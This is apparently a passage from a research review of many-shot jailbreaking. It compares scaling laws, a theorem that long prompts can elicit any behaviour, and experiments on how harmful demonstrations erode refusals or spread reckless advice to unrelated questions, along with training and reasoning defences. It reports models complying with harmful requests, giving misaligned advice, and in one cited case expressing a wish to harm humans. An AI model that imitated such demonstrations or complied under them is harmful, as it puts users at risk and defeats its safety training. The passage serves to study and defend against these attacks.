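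The two laws differ most at the ends of the curve. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.5, halving the remaining distance to the floor always takes four times as many examples, such as going from 10 to 40 or from 100 to 400. Under the Bayesian law, once French is the more likely behaviour, each halving takes about the same number of extra examples. A power law also falls fastest at the start, while the Bayesian probability can stay almost flat before it rises.

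Existing data barely distinguish the two laws. Arora and colleagues fitted both, as well as the bounded power law and a logistic curve, to seven instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights. The average errors were all between 16% and 17% of the mean probability. The logistic curve did best, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. They scored the fits on probabilities rather than on their logarithms, so the results for small numbers of examples, where the probabilities are tiny and the laws disagree, had very little effect on the scores.

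The Bayesian law predicted better than the other laws in one test. Arora and colleagues fitted each law to the first 5% of a curve from small models trained on artificial text, then predicted the rest. The Bayesian law's error was 0.049, against 0.062 for the power law and 0.114 for the bounded power law. A safety team would want to predict from a few examples, but nobody has shown that the Bayesian law's advantage carries over to large models trained on ordinary text.

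The Bayesian law's other advantage is that its parameters can be interpreted. Arora and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that tuning had lowered the prior probability of unsafe behaviour. With enough examples, though, the estimated probability of that behaviour still approached its maximum. On this reading, tuning made the behaviour less expected without making it harder to learn from the prompt. Arora and colleagues add that they haven't proved that language models are Bayesian, since other formulas fit equally well.

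The equation that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to personality questions combines the two approaches. With no steering, the demonstrated behaviour becomes the likelier one at:

*N* = (−*b*/*γ*)^(1/(1−*α*))

As before, *b* is the logarithm of the prior odds, *γ* is the strength of the evidence and *α* measures diminishing returns. This *α* is not the exponent in the power law above. Prior odds of one in a million have twice the logarithm of odds of one in a thousand, so if each example counted equally, the rarer behaviour would take twice as many examples to elicit. With *α* at ½, it would take four times as many. Lowering the prior is therefore a better defence when evidence has diminishing returns, though it only delays the switch to that behaviour.

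### Can a long enough prompt bring out any behaviour?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that this kind of training can at most postpone bad behaviour. They claim to prove, within their framework, that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt will bring it out. If so, training that makes bad behaviour rarer without removing it would never be safe against a determined user.

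Their proof treats the model's output as a mixture of a badly behaved component, with a small weight *w*, and a well-behaved one. Text typical of the bad component is evidence for it, so a prompt made of such text increases its weight. The number of sentences that is certain to be enough is:

(1/*β*) × (ln(1/*w*) + ln(1/*ε*) + ln 4)

Here *β* is the least evidence that a sentence provides on average, and *ε* is how close the model has to get to the component's bad behaviour. Let *β* be 2 and *ε* be 0.1, and suppose that French replies have a weight of one in a million. The formula gives 8.8, so nine sentences are enough. If the weight were a million times smaller, at one in a trillion, 16 sentences would be enough, which is only seven more.

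Wolf and colleagues extend the theorem to protective prompts and conversations. A protective prompt from the operator raises the guaranteed length in proportion to its own length. In a conversation, the model's well-behaved replies also count as evidence for the good component, so the user has to supply more text than in a single prompt. A supplied assistant turn avoids this requirement because it takes the place of a reply the model might have written well.

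The theorem is valid, but its assumptions are stronger than "any chance of showing a behaviour" suggests. The bad component must have a fixed positive weight and must behave badly after every possible prompt. Suppose a model answers in French 1% of the time, whatever came before. The probability of ten French answers in a row is then 1 in 10²⁰, and this probability approaches zero as the run gets longer. If the model contained a component that always answered in French, the probability of a run of any length would be at least that component's weight. The model therefore has no such component, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, and no prompt raises the rate above 1%.

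Each additional sentence must also provide evidence. The basic theorem requires an average of more than *β* per sentence, however long the prompt already is. Wolf and colleagues show that they can relax this requirement to let the evidence per sentence decline as a power law, which is closer to the diminishing returns in real models. But if each example provided half as much evidence as the one before, even an endless prompt would provide only twice as much as its first example, so a sufficiently unlikely behaviour would stay unlikely.

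In the 2023 measurements, harmful answers became more common as examples accumulated, which suggests that the models of the time were closer to Wolf and colleagues' mixture than to the model with the constant 1%. This supports the theorem as a description of those models, but doesn't show that it applies to every trained model. A model that learned to disregard examples when deciding whether to refuse would not meet the theorem's assumptions.

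Wolf and colleagues also tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat. They couldn't extract a bad component from the model, so they fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable as a stand-in. Their estimates implied that the original model should switch to disagreeable behavior after about three sentences of the copy's text, and it switched at about that point. A protective prompt delayed the switch by about one sentence. These results match the theory, but a separate fine-tuned model isn't a component of the original. Being disagreeable is also a much milder departure from training than answering a dangerous request, so the test is little evidence of how many examples would override a refusal.

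### Length or content?

In most many-shot experiments, adding examples also makes the prompt longer. A model might stop refusing because the examples show an assistant that answers, or because it handles long prompts badly.

For some behaviours, prompt length can't explain the effect. In the personality questions that Bigelow and colleagues used, "Yes" fits the personality for half of the statements and "No" for the other half. A model confused by a long prompt would score about 50%, so a model that scores close to 100% must be using the content of the examples. Length alone is also unlikely to make a model insult people who ask about cooking.

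Refusals are harder to interpret, because a model could stop refusing without learning anything from the examples. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of the number of examples from the effect of prompt length in Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models. They prepared sets of 128, 512 and 2,048 examples, with each set filling about 128,000 tokens. The attacks' success depended mainly on length, and much less on the number of examples, their topic or even whether they were harmful.

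Success also tended to rise, fall and then rise again near the maximum length, a pattern no simple power law can describe. Arora and colleagues left out the last tenth of the context window because they had noticed that many models deteriorate near the end. The final rise could be part of the same deterioration and have little to do with learning from examples.

In their main experiments, Kim and colleagues included an instruction that itself pushed the model towards misbehaving. When they used a safe instruction instead, the models mostly resisted, though they misbehaved somewhat more near the maximum length. This seriously complicates the main results, which may show that long prompts make models more likely to obey a bad instruction rather than to imitate examples.

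Removing the demonstrations altogether gives a cleaner test of length. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, gave AI agents harmful tasks and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding. With random tokens as padding, the models' refusals changed in different directions:

- GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of the tasks without padding and about 40% with 200,000 tokens.
- Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and refused less as the padding grew. The paper's abstract puts the final rate at about 10%, but its results section describes a fall by half, which would be about 40%.
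- GPT-5 had a very high refusal rate throughout.
- DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less with up to 50,000 tokens of padding, then more as it neared the limit of its context window.

Prompt length can clearly affect how often models refuse, but not in a consistent direction. Fewer refusals also didn't necessarily mean more harm. With 200,000 tokens of padding, Grok 4 Fast failed even the harmless versions of the tasks, so it had become less capable overall. Hadeliya and colleagues also suspect that some of the additional refusals had causes other than safety training.

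Length alone therefore can't explain the steady rise in success rates on Claude 2.0, unless that model responded to long prompts as Grok 4 Fast did. Anil and colleagues' first table can't rule out that possibility, because prompt length rises with the number of examples. A better experiment would fix the prompt length at, say, 50,000 tokens, start with neutral text and a neutral instruction, and replace the text with demonstrations a few at a time. If compliance rose with the number of demonstrations, the examples would be responsible for the increase. Running the same test with demonstrations of refusals would show whether the model was responding to the content of the examples or just to their format.

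## Which features of the examples matter: their content, their format, or the cue to continue them?

A many-shot prompt usually combines harmful text, a question-and-answer layout and a pattern of assistant behaviour that the model can continue. Adding examples increases all three, so you can't tell from a rising success rate which one the model responds to. In 2026, three groups of researchers varied them separately in experiments, and their results differ sharply from model to model.

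### Harmless and harmful examples of compliance

Suppose a prompt shows an assistant answering 40 recipe questions and 10 dangerous requests. The Bayesian calculation from earlier predicts that only the 10 dangerous examples should count. An ordinary assistant and one that answers everything would both answer a recipe question, so the recipe examples don't change the odds between the two. A model that learned only "do what the user asks" should instead treat all 50 examples alike, because the assistant does what the user asked in every one.

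In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Dai and Patel (2026) tested both predictions on four models. They supplied up to 128 examples as earlier turns of the conversation, then made one of 1,404 requests that a model should refuse. They used each request twice, with different examples each time. A classifier identified refusals, and they counted every other reply as compliance, even if it was vague or useless.

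With the total number of examples fixed, three of the models generally complied more often as the share of harmful examples rose. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, barely changed. Dai and Patel then held the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32, added harmless ones, and fitted this equation to the results:

ln(odds of compliance) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ ln(*h* + 1) + *β*₂ ln(*b* + 1)

Here *h* is the number of harmful examples and *b* the number of harmless ones. If *β*₂ is negative, harmless examples make the model less likely to comply with a harmful request. The last column of the table shows the effect each fitted value implies for 31 harmless examples, which multiply the odds of compliance by 32 to the power *β*₂.

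| Model | Compliance with no examples | *β*₂ | Change in odds from 31 harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | × 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | × 0.54 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 (not significant) | × 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | × 1.12 |

If Gemma complied half the time after a set of harmful examples, 31 harmless ones would lower that to about a third of the time. More surprisingly, Llama complied 10.5 percentage points less often after 48 harmless and 16 harmful examples than with no examples, even though all 64 showed an assistant complying.

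OLMo fits the Bayesian prediction, but Llama and Gemma don't. Dai and Patel suggest that harmless examples evoke the "helpful and harmless" assistant persona that these two models learned in post-training. This could still fit the Bayesian account if the requests count as evidence along with the answers. People presumably ask an unrestricted assistant for fewer recipes, so a recipe request is evidence of an ordinary conversation.

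Prompt length is another possible explanation, since Dai and Patel didn't compare the harmless examples with filler text of the same length. Distance between the harmful examples and the final request is a less likely explanation, because the harmful examples in these prompts came right before the request, however many harmless ones preceded them.

Wording doesn't explain the difference between the two kinds of example either. Dai and Patel repeated the tests in which they varied the share of harmful examples, first using harmless requests that only sounded dangerous. They then used harmful requests that a model had rewritten to be harmless while keeping the sentence structure. The trends stayed the same, so the models apparently responded to whether the request was harmful. With the rewritten requests, though, the share of harmful examples made no significant difference to GPT-OSS at any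 length, so Dai and Patel's conclusion that all four models distinguish the two kinds is too strong.

The position of the examples also mattered. With 32 examples of each kind, moving the harmless ones from the start of the prompt to the end lowered compliance by about 35 points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. Harmful examples had about as little effect in the middle as at the beginning. GPT-3 was similarly biased toward the last label in its prompt.

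### Copying a format without complying

Dai and Patel began every example answer with the same few words, either a neutral label or an agreeable phrase. To compare compliance with simple imitation, they checked separately whether the model copied those words and whether it complied.

Llama copied the neutral label in 87% of its refusals, so it had picked up the format even when it refused. When the share of harmful examples rose from a quarter to three quarters, its compliance rate rose from 10.5 points below the no-example level to 17 points above it, though it copied the label about 90% of the time throughout.

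Gemma behaved in nearly the opposite way. Its compliance rate was 34 to 42 percentage points higher with examples than without, but it copied the neutral label in fewer than 3% of its replies. It copied the agreeable phrase in 52% of the replies in which it complied, but in only 0.1% of its refusals. Dai and Patel conclude that when Gemma refuses, the refusal overrides everything it has picked up from the examples, including their format. That may explain the results for the agreeable phrase, but it can't explain why Gemma also rarely copied the neutral label, because it complied with more than half of the requests in the matching tests.

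OLMo fell between the two, and GPT-OSS copied almost nothing because it gave a standard refusal. Imitating a format and giving up a refusal are therefore at least partly separate, and either can happen without the other.

### What preference optimisation changed in OLMo

OLMo's developers publish the model as it stood after each stage of post-training, so Dai and Patel could repeat the test on earlier versions.

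| Version of OLMo-3.1-32B | *β*₂ | Change in odds from 31 harmless examples |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | +0.092 | × 1.37 |
| After direct preference optimisation | −0.011 (not significant) | × 0.96 |
| After reinforcement learning | −0.012 (not significant) | × 0.96 |

After supervised fine-tuning alone, harmless examples made the model more willing to answer harmful requests, as if it had learned from them to comply in general. Preference optimisation removed this effect. Reinforcement learning then lowered compliance overall, and harmless examples still made no difference.

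This agrees with Camassa and Shiller's finding that preference optimisation greatly improved the same model's ability to keep following an instruction after one contrary answer. In both cases the model became less likely to base its next response on what the assistant had just done.

It is harder to tell whether the method or the data was responsible, because the stages used different training material. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that OLMo 3's preference stage included 10,000 pairs of multi-turn conversations. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists those conversations only under preference optimisation, so the model may simply have had more practice with long conversations. However, the developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes a related experiment on reasoning tasks in which further fine-tuning on the preferred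 answers made the model worse, while training it to prefer them over weaker answers made it better. The contrast between good and bad answers evidently teaches something that good answers alone don't. Someone could fine-tune OLMo's first version on only the preferred answers and repeat the test with harmless examples.

Preference optimisation can make models less safe in some respects. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that it raised the rate of unsafe answers to direct requests in the 7-billion-weight OLMo 3. The finished chat model gave unsafe answers to 9.8% of the requests in one benchmark, up from 4.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Its tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts also more than doubled at the preference stage. Results were better in other models. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), a version of Gemma-2-9B trained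 with a related preference method answered none of the harmful requests in one test, while the fine-tuned version answered about 31%.

Dai and Patel found that a particular side effect of harmless examples disappeared at the preference optimisation stage in one training run of one model. This supports a narrower claim than the one in their abstract, where they call preference optimisation "the critical training stage".

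### Bad advice that spreads to other subjects

In Dai and Patel's tests, the final request resembled the harmful examples. More surprisingly, a narrow set of bad answers can also lead a model to behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Researchers first saw this after fine-tuning. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) cites the best-known case, in which models that had learned to write insecure code later expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world.

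*Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether examples in a prompt could do the same to models from the Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen families. With 16 narrow examples, the models gave misaligned answers to between 1% and 24% of harmless, unrelated questions, depending on the model and the subject of the examples. The effect sometimes appeared with as few as two examples.

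Larger models were usually more susceptible, and explicit reasoning didn't reliably protect them. Camassa and Shiller, by contrast, found that reasoning helped two models a great deal. This may be because their prompts contained an instruction that the models could rediscover when they reasoned about the conversation. If a prompt contains only bad advice and a new question, reasoning about what response fits the conversation could lead to more bad advice.

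Afonin and colleagues explain the effect as a conflict between being safe and following the context, both of which models learn to do. In most conversations, these lead to the same answer. When a prompt is full of bad advice, they lead to different answers, and the model gives a misaligned one if it puts the context first. Consistent with this explanation, instructing the model to prioritise safety reduced misaligned answers, and instructing it to prioritise the context increased them.

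This result supports the hypothesis less than it seems to. A model told to put safety first would probably give safer answers whatever had caused the bad ones, so most rival explanations predict the same result. The hypothesis also doesn't explain why the behaviour spreads to other topics, since a model could follow a context of bad financial advice by giving bad advice only about money. To explain the spread, the hypothesis would have to specify what in the context the model is following.

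### The same answers as demonstrations or as documents

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly object in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* that "context" covers too many things. A document in a prompt offers information, whereas an example answer shows how to respond. For example, a page of French text pasted into an English conversation gives a model much less reason to switch languages than five French answers do.

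The researchers took eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports and presented the same wording either as an assistant's answers or as documents to consult. They followed these with one of 64 questions, mostly on other subjects. They repeated this with ten separate sets of eight for each subject so that the results wouldn't depend on a single set. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, at least 50 for coherence.

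In the main results, which come from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 30.6% of answers were misaligned after demonstrations of the financial advice and 0.6% after documents, a gap of 30.0 percentage points. With the sports advice, the gap was 31.6 points. All twenty sets produced a gap in the same direction, ranging from 11 to 44 points. When Liu and colleagues removed every question with even a loose connection to money, physical risk, health or crime, the gaps were still 27.4 points for the financial advice and 30.0 for the sports advice, so the effect of the bad advice had spread to unrelated topics.

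A demonstration and a document differ in several ways, including their layout and whether the original questions appear. So the researchers took one set of financial advice and changed its presentation step by step.

| How the prompt presented the advice | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Documents to consult | 0.0% |
| Questions and answers, described as bad examples | 0.0% |
| Questions and answers, described as other people's cases | 0.8% |
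| A log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| The log, plus a request to continue in the same way | 52.3% |
| Documents, plus a request to continue in the same way | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer layout had no effect when the prompt described the answers as mistakes. Documents had a very large effect once the prompt asked the model to continue in the same way. The content still had to be reckless, because the model never gave a misaligned answer when asked to continue sensible advice of the same length.

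The two rows with an explicit request are less remarkable than they appear. A model that gives reckless advice when told to imitate it has done what the user asked, and Liu and colleagues accept that ordinary instruction following would predict this. The demonstrations are more interesting because nobody asked the model to imitate them.

### Whose words they are

The next experiment used real conversation turns instead of one long user message. The bad answers appeared as the assistant's earlier replies or as the output of a tool, such as a search function. Half of the prompts also contained the request to continue.

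| Model and subject | Assistant's replies | With request | Tool output | With request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, finance | 4.8% | 52.4% | 0.0% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 1.0% | 45.7% | 1.0% | 45.7% |
| Grok 4.1, finance | 0.0% | 35.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 0.0% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% |

With the request, Gemini imitated the bad advice wherever it came from. Grok imitated it far more often when the advice stood in the assistant's own turns. (The difference between the two sources in Grok just missed significance after a correction for multiple tests, although the estimates are large.)

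Without the request, supplied assistant turns had almost no effect, whereas demonstrations inside a single message had made 53% to 68% of Gemini's answers to the same questions misaligned. This is surprising, since a supplied turn seems like stronger evidence of how the assistant behaves. Perhaps the model treats a block of examples ending in a blank answer as text to complete, but treats a new question in an ordinary chat as separate from the earlier turns. Post-training consists largely of ordinary chats, so a model could have learned to answer each new question on its merits.

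### Checking the judge and adding a system prompt

All of these rates depend on Claude's labels, so Liu and colleagues had two annotators check 320 answers from the main experiment without knowing which prompts had produced them. The annotators agreed with each other on 98% of the answers, and Claude's labels matched their final verdict on 97%. In the financial sample, human reviewers judged 31.3% of the answers after demonstrations to be misaligned and none of those after documents, so bias in Claude's labels doesn't explain the gap.

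In a further check, a single rater judged 80 answers from the later experiments. The rater agreed with Claude on all 14 answers it had called misaligned and found 20 more. All 20 came from conditions that asked the model to continue the pattern. The sample included 11 answers that Gemini gave after such a request. The rater judged all 11 misaligned, while Claude judged only 2 misaligned. The true rates for Gemini may therefore be well above those in the table. If they are close to 100% for both assistant replies and tool output, the experiment couldn't have detected a difference between the two.

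Liu and colleagues also tested whether a system prompt could cancel the request. They left the user's message unchanged and added a system message that labelled the supplied material as untrusted evidence. In each of four comparisons, misaligned answers fell from between 40% and 56% to none out of 105. A separate check, in which the model had to find a code inside the untrusted material, showed that it could still use the information there. The system message both described the material and outranked the user's request, so the experiment can't separate those two effects. The researchers also fixed the requests in advance and didn't try to adapt them to the system message.

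### Models that show no gap

Grok 4.1's gap was smaller than Gemini's, at 10.9 points with the financial advice. Kimi K2.5 had a gap of 6.2 points after demonstrations of false beliefs and almost none after financial advice. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers.

These three zeros come from a screening test with only 32 answers per condition. A model that gives misaligned answers 9% of the time would produce none in 32 answers about one time in twenty. The screening rules out an effect as large as Gemini's but could have missed one nearly as large as Grok's.

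Open models from the Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 72 billion weights, showed no consistent gap with up to 128 examples. Most of them refused or became incoherent. More examples didn't spread bad advice further in Gemini either. Its rate of bad advice after financial demonstrations was 41% with two examples, 40% with eight and 8% with 64. Liu and colleagues used only one set of examples in this test, so they can't tell whether the number, the length or the particular examples caused the drop. Anil and colleagues measured the opposite trend for harmful requests in 2023 models.

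### Do the results fit together?

All three groups found that some models are far more susceptible than others. Dai and Patel's results, like those of Liu and colleagues, also show that content matters, because examples of a helpful assistant did little or nothing to unlock harmful answers in a finished model unless the help itself was harmful.

The studies disagree most clearly about supplied assistant turns. In Dai and Patel's tests, these turns raised Gemma's compliance from 22% to more than half without a request to continue. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, they had almost no effect on Gemini or Grok without such a request. The two studies used different models and different kinds of questions. A dangerous request after a series of answered dangerous requests continues the series, while a question about loneliness after a series of investment tips changes the subject.

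A retrieval experiment by Liu and colleagues supports this reading. They let Gemini search a collection of reckless and sensible advice and asked it to continue in the style of what it had found. On questions about money, 18.8% of its answers were unsafe. On the general questions, only 4.5% of the coherent answers were misaligned, which wasn't significantly more than without the request. Bad examples seem to affect similar questions much more easily than unrelated ones.

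The results for Qwen also conflict, but less sharply. Afonin and colleagues list it among the families in which they found emergent misalignment, while Liu and colleagues found none in Qwen3.5. Both may be right, because a rate near the bottom of the 1% to 24% range could easily produce no misaligned answers out of 32. The finding that larger models are more susceptible is harder to extend to the latest systems. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are surely larger than most of the open models in these tests, yet they resisted, so their training probably matters more than their size.

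### Copying text, inferring a task or inferring a character

Llama tends to start its refusals with the examples' opening words, which is plain copying. Copying is a poor explanation for the misaligned answers, though. The prompts that described the answers as bad examples contained the same text as the demonstrations, in much the same layout. A mechanism that only matched text should have produced misaligned answers with both kinds of prompt.

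The results are better explained by the model inferring a task from the examples. Describing the answers as mistakes changes the task, so it should change the response, and it did. The early version of OLMo seems to have inferred "do what the user asks" from harmless examples. Gemini may have inferred "give reckless advice", which applies to almost any question. In one example from Liu and colleagues, someone feels isolated after moving abroad, and the model recommends cutting off all contact with friends and family back home. This applies the attitude of the extreme-sports advice to a new subject, and the model could have done so without imagining anyone who wishes the user harm.

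Marks and colleagues propose that models infer a character, and they suggest asking of each training example what sort of person would give that answer to that question. Insecure code in reply to an ordinary request suggests someone malicious or careless, and training on it makes the assistant more like that person. When the training requests explicitly ask for insecure code, the same answer suggests only obedience, and the broad misalignment doesn't appear. The result with the "bad examples" label looks like the same effect inside a prompt. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* also supports this account, at least after fine-tuning, by tracing the bad behaviour mainly to a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of activity inside the model.

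The best evidence that models infer a character from examples in a prompt comes from harmless facts. In *In Context Learning Alone Can Induce Weird Generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models biographical details that fit Adolf Hitler, such as his place of birth and favourite music, without naming him. After about six of them, Llama 3.3 70B began to identify itself as Hitler, and its answers to unrelated questions became much less aligned. No example contained a political opinion, so the model must have supplied the opinions from what it had learned about Hitler. It could not have produced them by copying the examples or by following a task such as "give reckless advice".

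The authors qualify this in a reply to a reader, saying that the models often recognise that they are being asked to play someone, so the effect is "largely role-play". The model also needs to know the character well. Fine-tuning a model on old-fashioned bird names makes it behave as if it lived in the 19th century, but even 90 of these names had essentially no effect when used as examples in a prompt.

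Liu and colleagues found that describing a reckless character, with no examples, produced misaligned answers at about the same rate (69%) as financial documents with a request to continue them (66%). This shows that a character description can produce such answers, but not that the documents work by suggesting a character. They also found a direction in GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity that tracked the combination of bad content and a request to continue. Pushing the model along that direction didn't induce misaligned answers, and pushing against it had no clearer effect than using unrelated directions.

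Internal measurements may struggle to show whether a model has inferred a task or a character, because a character can be described as a kind of task. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) treats "answer as this person would" as one more task with its own vector. But the two explanations can still predict different behaviour. After eight examples of reckless financial advice, researchers could ask the model for the capital of Peru. A model that had inferred the task of giving reckless advice should still answer correctly, whereas one that had inferred an assistant who wants to hurt the user might give a false answer.

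## Can training make a model resist harmful examples?

Developers can give a model prompts full of harmful examples and train it to refuse anyway. Anil and colleagues tried this and concluded that it only raises the number of examples needed to make the model comply. Two other teams reported that similar training almost removed the problem. The teams tested prompts of very different lengths, which could explain much of the disagreement.

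### Less likely at the outset, but learned just as fast

Anil and colleagues first studied ordinary post-training, measuring the negative log-likelihood of insulting or deceptive answers after different numbers of examples at several points during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These answers became less likely as training went on, but additional examples still raised their probability. In the power law, the scale *C* rose and the exponent *α* did not fall.

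They then trained models directly on many-shot prompts. In the supervised version, they paired prompts containing up to ten harmful examples with harmless answers, then tested the model on prompts containing up to 30. The scale rose again, and the exponent hardly changed.

The reinforcement learning version used a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family. The researchers replaced the usual safety prompts in its training with many-shot prompts of up to ten examples, and a second model penalised harmful answers. The result was the same, and it didn't depend much on how many of the training prompts were many-shot.

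This evidence against training is weaker than it may appear. The conclusion is about prompts of any length, but the supervised test stopped at 30 examples. Without targeted training, Claude 2.0 answered more than three times as many deceptive requests after 205 examples as after 32, so most of the danger came from prompts longer than those tested. The researchers also measured log-likelihoods here, not how often the trained models complied.

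Anil and colleagues accept that a higher scale may be enough for a model with a limited context window, and that a qualitatively different kind of fine-tuning might do better. They argue that fine-tuning would have to lower the exponent or raise the floor *K* to work however long the prompt is. Their own training didn't noticeably change either one.

### Training on longer prompts

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, got a much better result with Llama 3.1 8B. Panickssery also co-wrote the earlier paper. They fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 conversations. Some contained 8 to 49 examples of an assistant answering harmful questions, or 8 to 65 examples of one insulting people, and ended with a refusal or a polite answer. They trained the model only on that final reply, not on the harmful or insulting replies before it. The remaining conversations were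 ordinary chats and number puzzles, included to preserve the model's normal abilities.

The model then answered new questions after seeing 48 bad examples, or 28 for the third set of harmful questions, and two other models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, judged its replies.

| Test | Appropriate replies before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, same source as in training | 54–56% | 98% |
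| Harmful questions, second source | 71% | 99% |
| Harmful questions, third source | 78–79% | 96% |
| Questions after insulting answers | 3–4% | 97–100% |

The exponent changed too. On three of the four sets, additional examples no longer made the bad answers more likely. On the fourth set, which came from the same source as the training questions, the bad answers still became slightly more likely with more examples.

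Ackerman and Panickssery estimated how many examples it would take for this slow decline to lead to failures. After 48 examples, the logarithm of the negative log-likelihood per token was 0.03, and it fell by about 0.011 with each doubling of the examples. They think failures begin at around zero. At that rate, the value would reach zero after 2.7 more doublings, or about 320 examples. Their own rounder estimate is 256 examples and 32,000 tokens. Because the decline is so slow, the estimate depends heavily on the exact threshold. If failures began at −0.03 instead, it would take about 2,100 examples.

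Ackerman and Panickssery treat 32,000 tokens as out of reach because they give the model's context window as 8,192 tokens, which was the limit of the original Llama 3. Llama 3.1 accepts about 128,000, and Kim and colleagues filled that space in the experiments described earlier. Ackerman and Panickssery could therefore have tested their prediction, and a user could send a 32,000-token prompt.

They also tried to make the model recognise the bad answers as someone else's text by steering its internal activity. This either had no effect or disrupted ordinary learning from examples. In another variation, they trained the model to predict some of the bad answers as well as the good final one. This flattened the curve very well, but they abandoned it because the model might have been learning to misbehave.

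### Do the results contradict each other?

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 family, makes the strongest claim for this kind of training. Meta fine-tuned the models on safe answers that followed unsafe examples, and reports that this effectively neutralised even prompts with 256 examples. The report describes the training in only a few sentences and doesn't say how long the training prompts were.

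| | Most examples in training | Most in testing | What the test measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues | 10 | 30 | Probability of chosen harmful answers | Exponent unchanged |
| Ackerman and Panickssery | 49 or 65 | 48 | Probability and actual replies | Slope near zero, few failures |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Not given | 256 | Actual replies | Attack "neutralised" |

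All three results could be right. Anil and colleagues found that training on short prompts didn't protect a model against prompts three times as long. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on prompts at least as long as the ones they tested, so they didn't test whether protection extends to prompts longer than those used in training.

They explain the disagreement differently. In half of their many-shot training prompts, the planted conversation had made-up role labels instead of the standard markers. They say that without this variety, the model didn't generalise beyond its training set. This is plausible, since a model that has seen only one layout might learn to resist that layout rather than the pattern itself. But the two studies also differed in prompt length, model and data, so the labels may not be the whole explanation.

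Meta's claim is harder to assess because the final request in its test was unrelated to the examples. In one of Anil and colleagues' tests, a prompt whose only examples were discriminatory answers did not make Claude 2.0 answer deceptive requests. A model could therefore pass a test with unrelated requests and still fail when the request resembles the examples.

The figures in the table of replies suggest that this happened. Ackerman and Panickssery started from the finished Llama 3.1 8B, from the model family that Meta's report covers. After 48 examples on similar subjects, nearly half of its replies to one set of harmful questions were inappropriate. Meta published comparisons only for its 405-billion-weight model, which it may have protected better than the small one. If it did not, "neutralised" applies to a narrower case than the word suggests.

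Researchers could settle much of this by training three versions of the same model, on prompts of up to 10, 50 and 250 examples, and testing each on prompts of up to 1,000. If the exponent stayed low well beyond the longest training prompt, the model would have learned to ignore the pattern. If it rose again just past that length, developers would have to train on prompts as long as the context window allows, which is expensive but possible.

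More recent evidence is mixed. In Dai and Patel's tests, preference optimisation stopped harmless examples from weakening OLMo 3.1's refusals, but the finished model still complied more often as the share of harmful examples rose. Chen and colleagues still treated many-shot prompts as an unsolved problem in 2026 and looked for a defence that needs no training.

### More reasoning before the answer

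A model can also think longer before it answers, which takes more computation but no new training. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini. They hadn't trained either model to resist many-shot prompts.

Their main many-shot test used arithmetic and other maths problems. The prompt told the model to ignore everything between two markers, and the text between them contained solved problems with wrong answers. Depending on the version, every answer was either 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven. Larger numbers of examples misled the model more often, but for any given number of examples, the error rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more.

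There was an exception in the version with answers seven times too large. With very little reasoning, the model mostly resisted the examples, and a little more reasoning made it *more* likely to follow them. The researchers think the model needed some reasoning to work out the pattern well enough to continue it, and further reasoning to reject it.

These models were explicitly told to ignore the examples, and every problem had one right answer, so the test is closer to the English/French case than to a trained refusal. The result is consistent with Camassa and Shiller's finding that reasoning helped two models follow a user's instruction.

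The results were less encouraging with harmful requests. Many-shot prompts succeeded less than 5% of the time on the original requests and up to 25% on a reworded set, and more reasoning brought no clear improvement. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, because it was often debatable whether an answer broke the rules. If so, the experiment can't show whether reasoning protects a refusal. Afonin and colleagues later found that reasoning didn't reliably stop bad advice from spreading, which is a reason to doubt that it does.

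Zaremba and colleagues also say that reasoning can help only if a model can tell the parts of its prompt apart and knows a rule that covers the case. Extra reasoning mainly helps the model apply that rule to an unfamiliar prompt. A model that mistakes supplied answers for its own may reason carefully from a false premise, much as Hermes-4 did when it decided that the user must have meant French.

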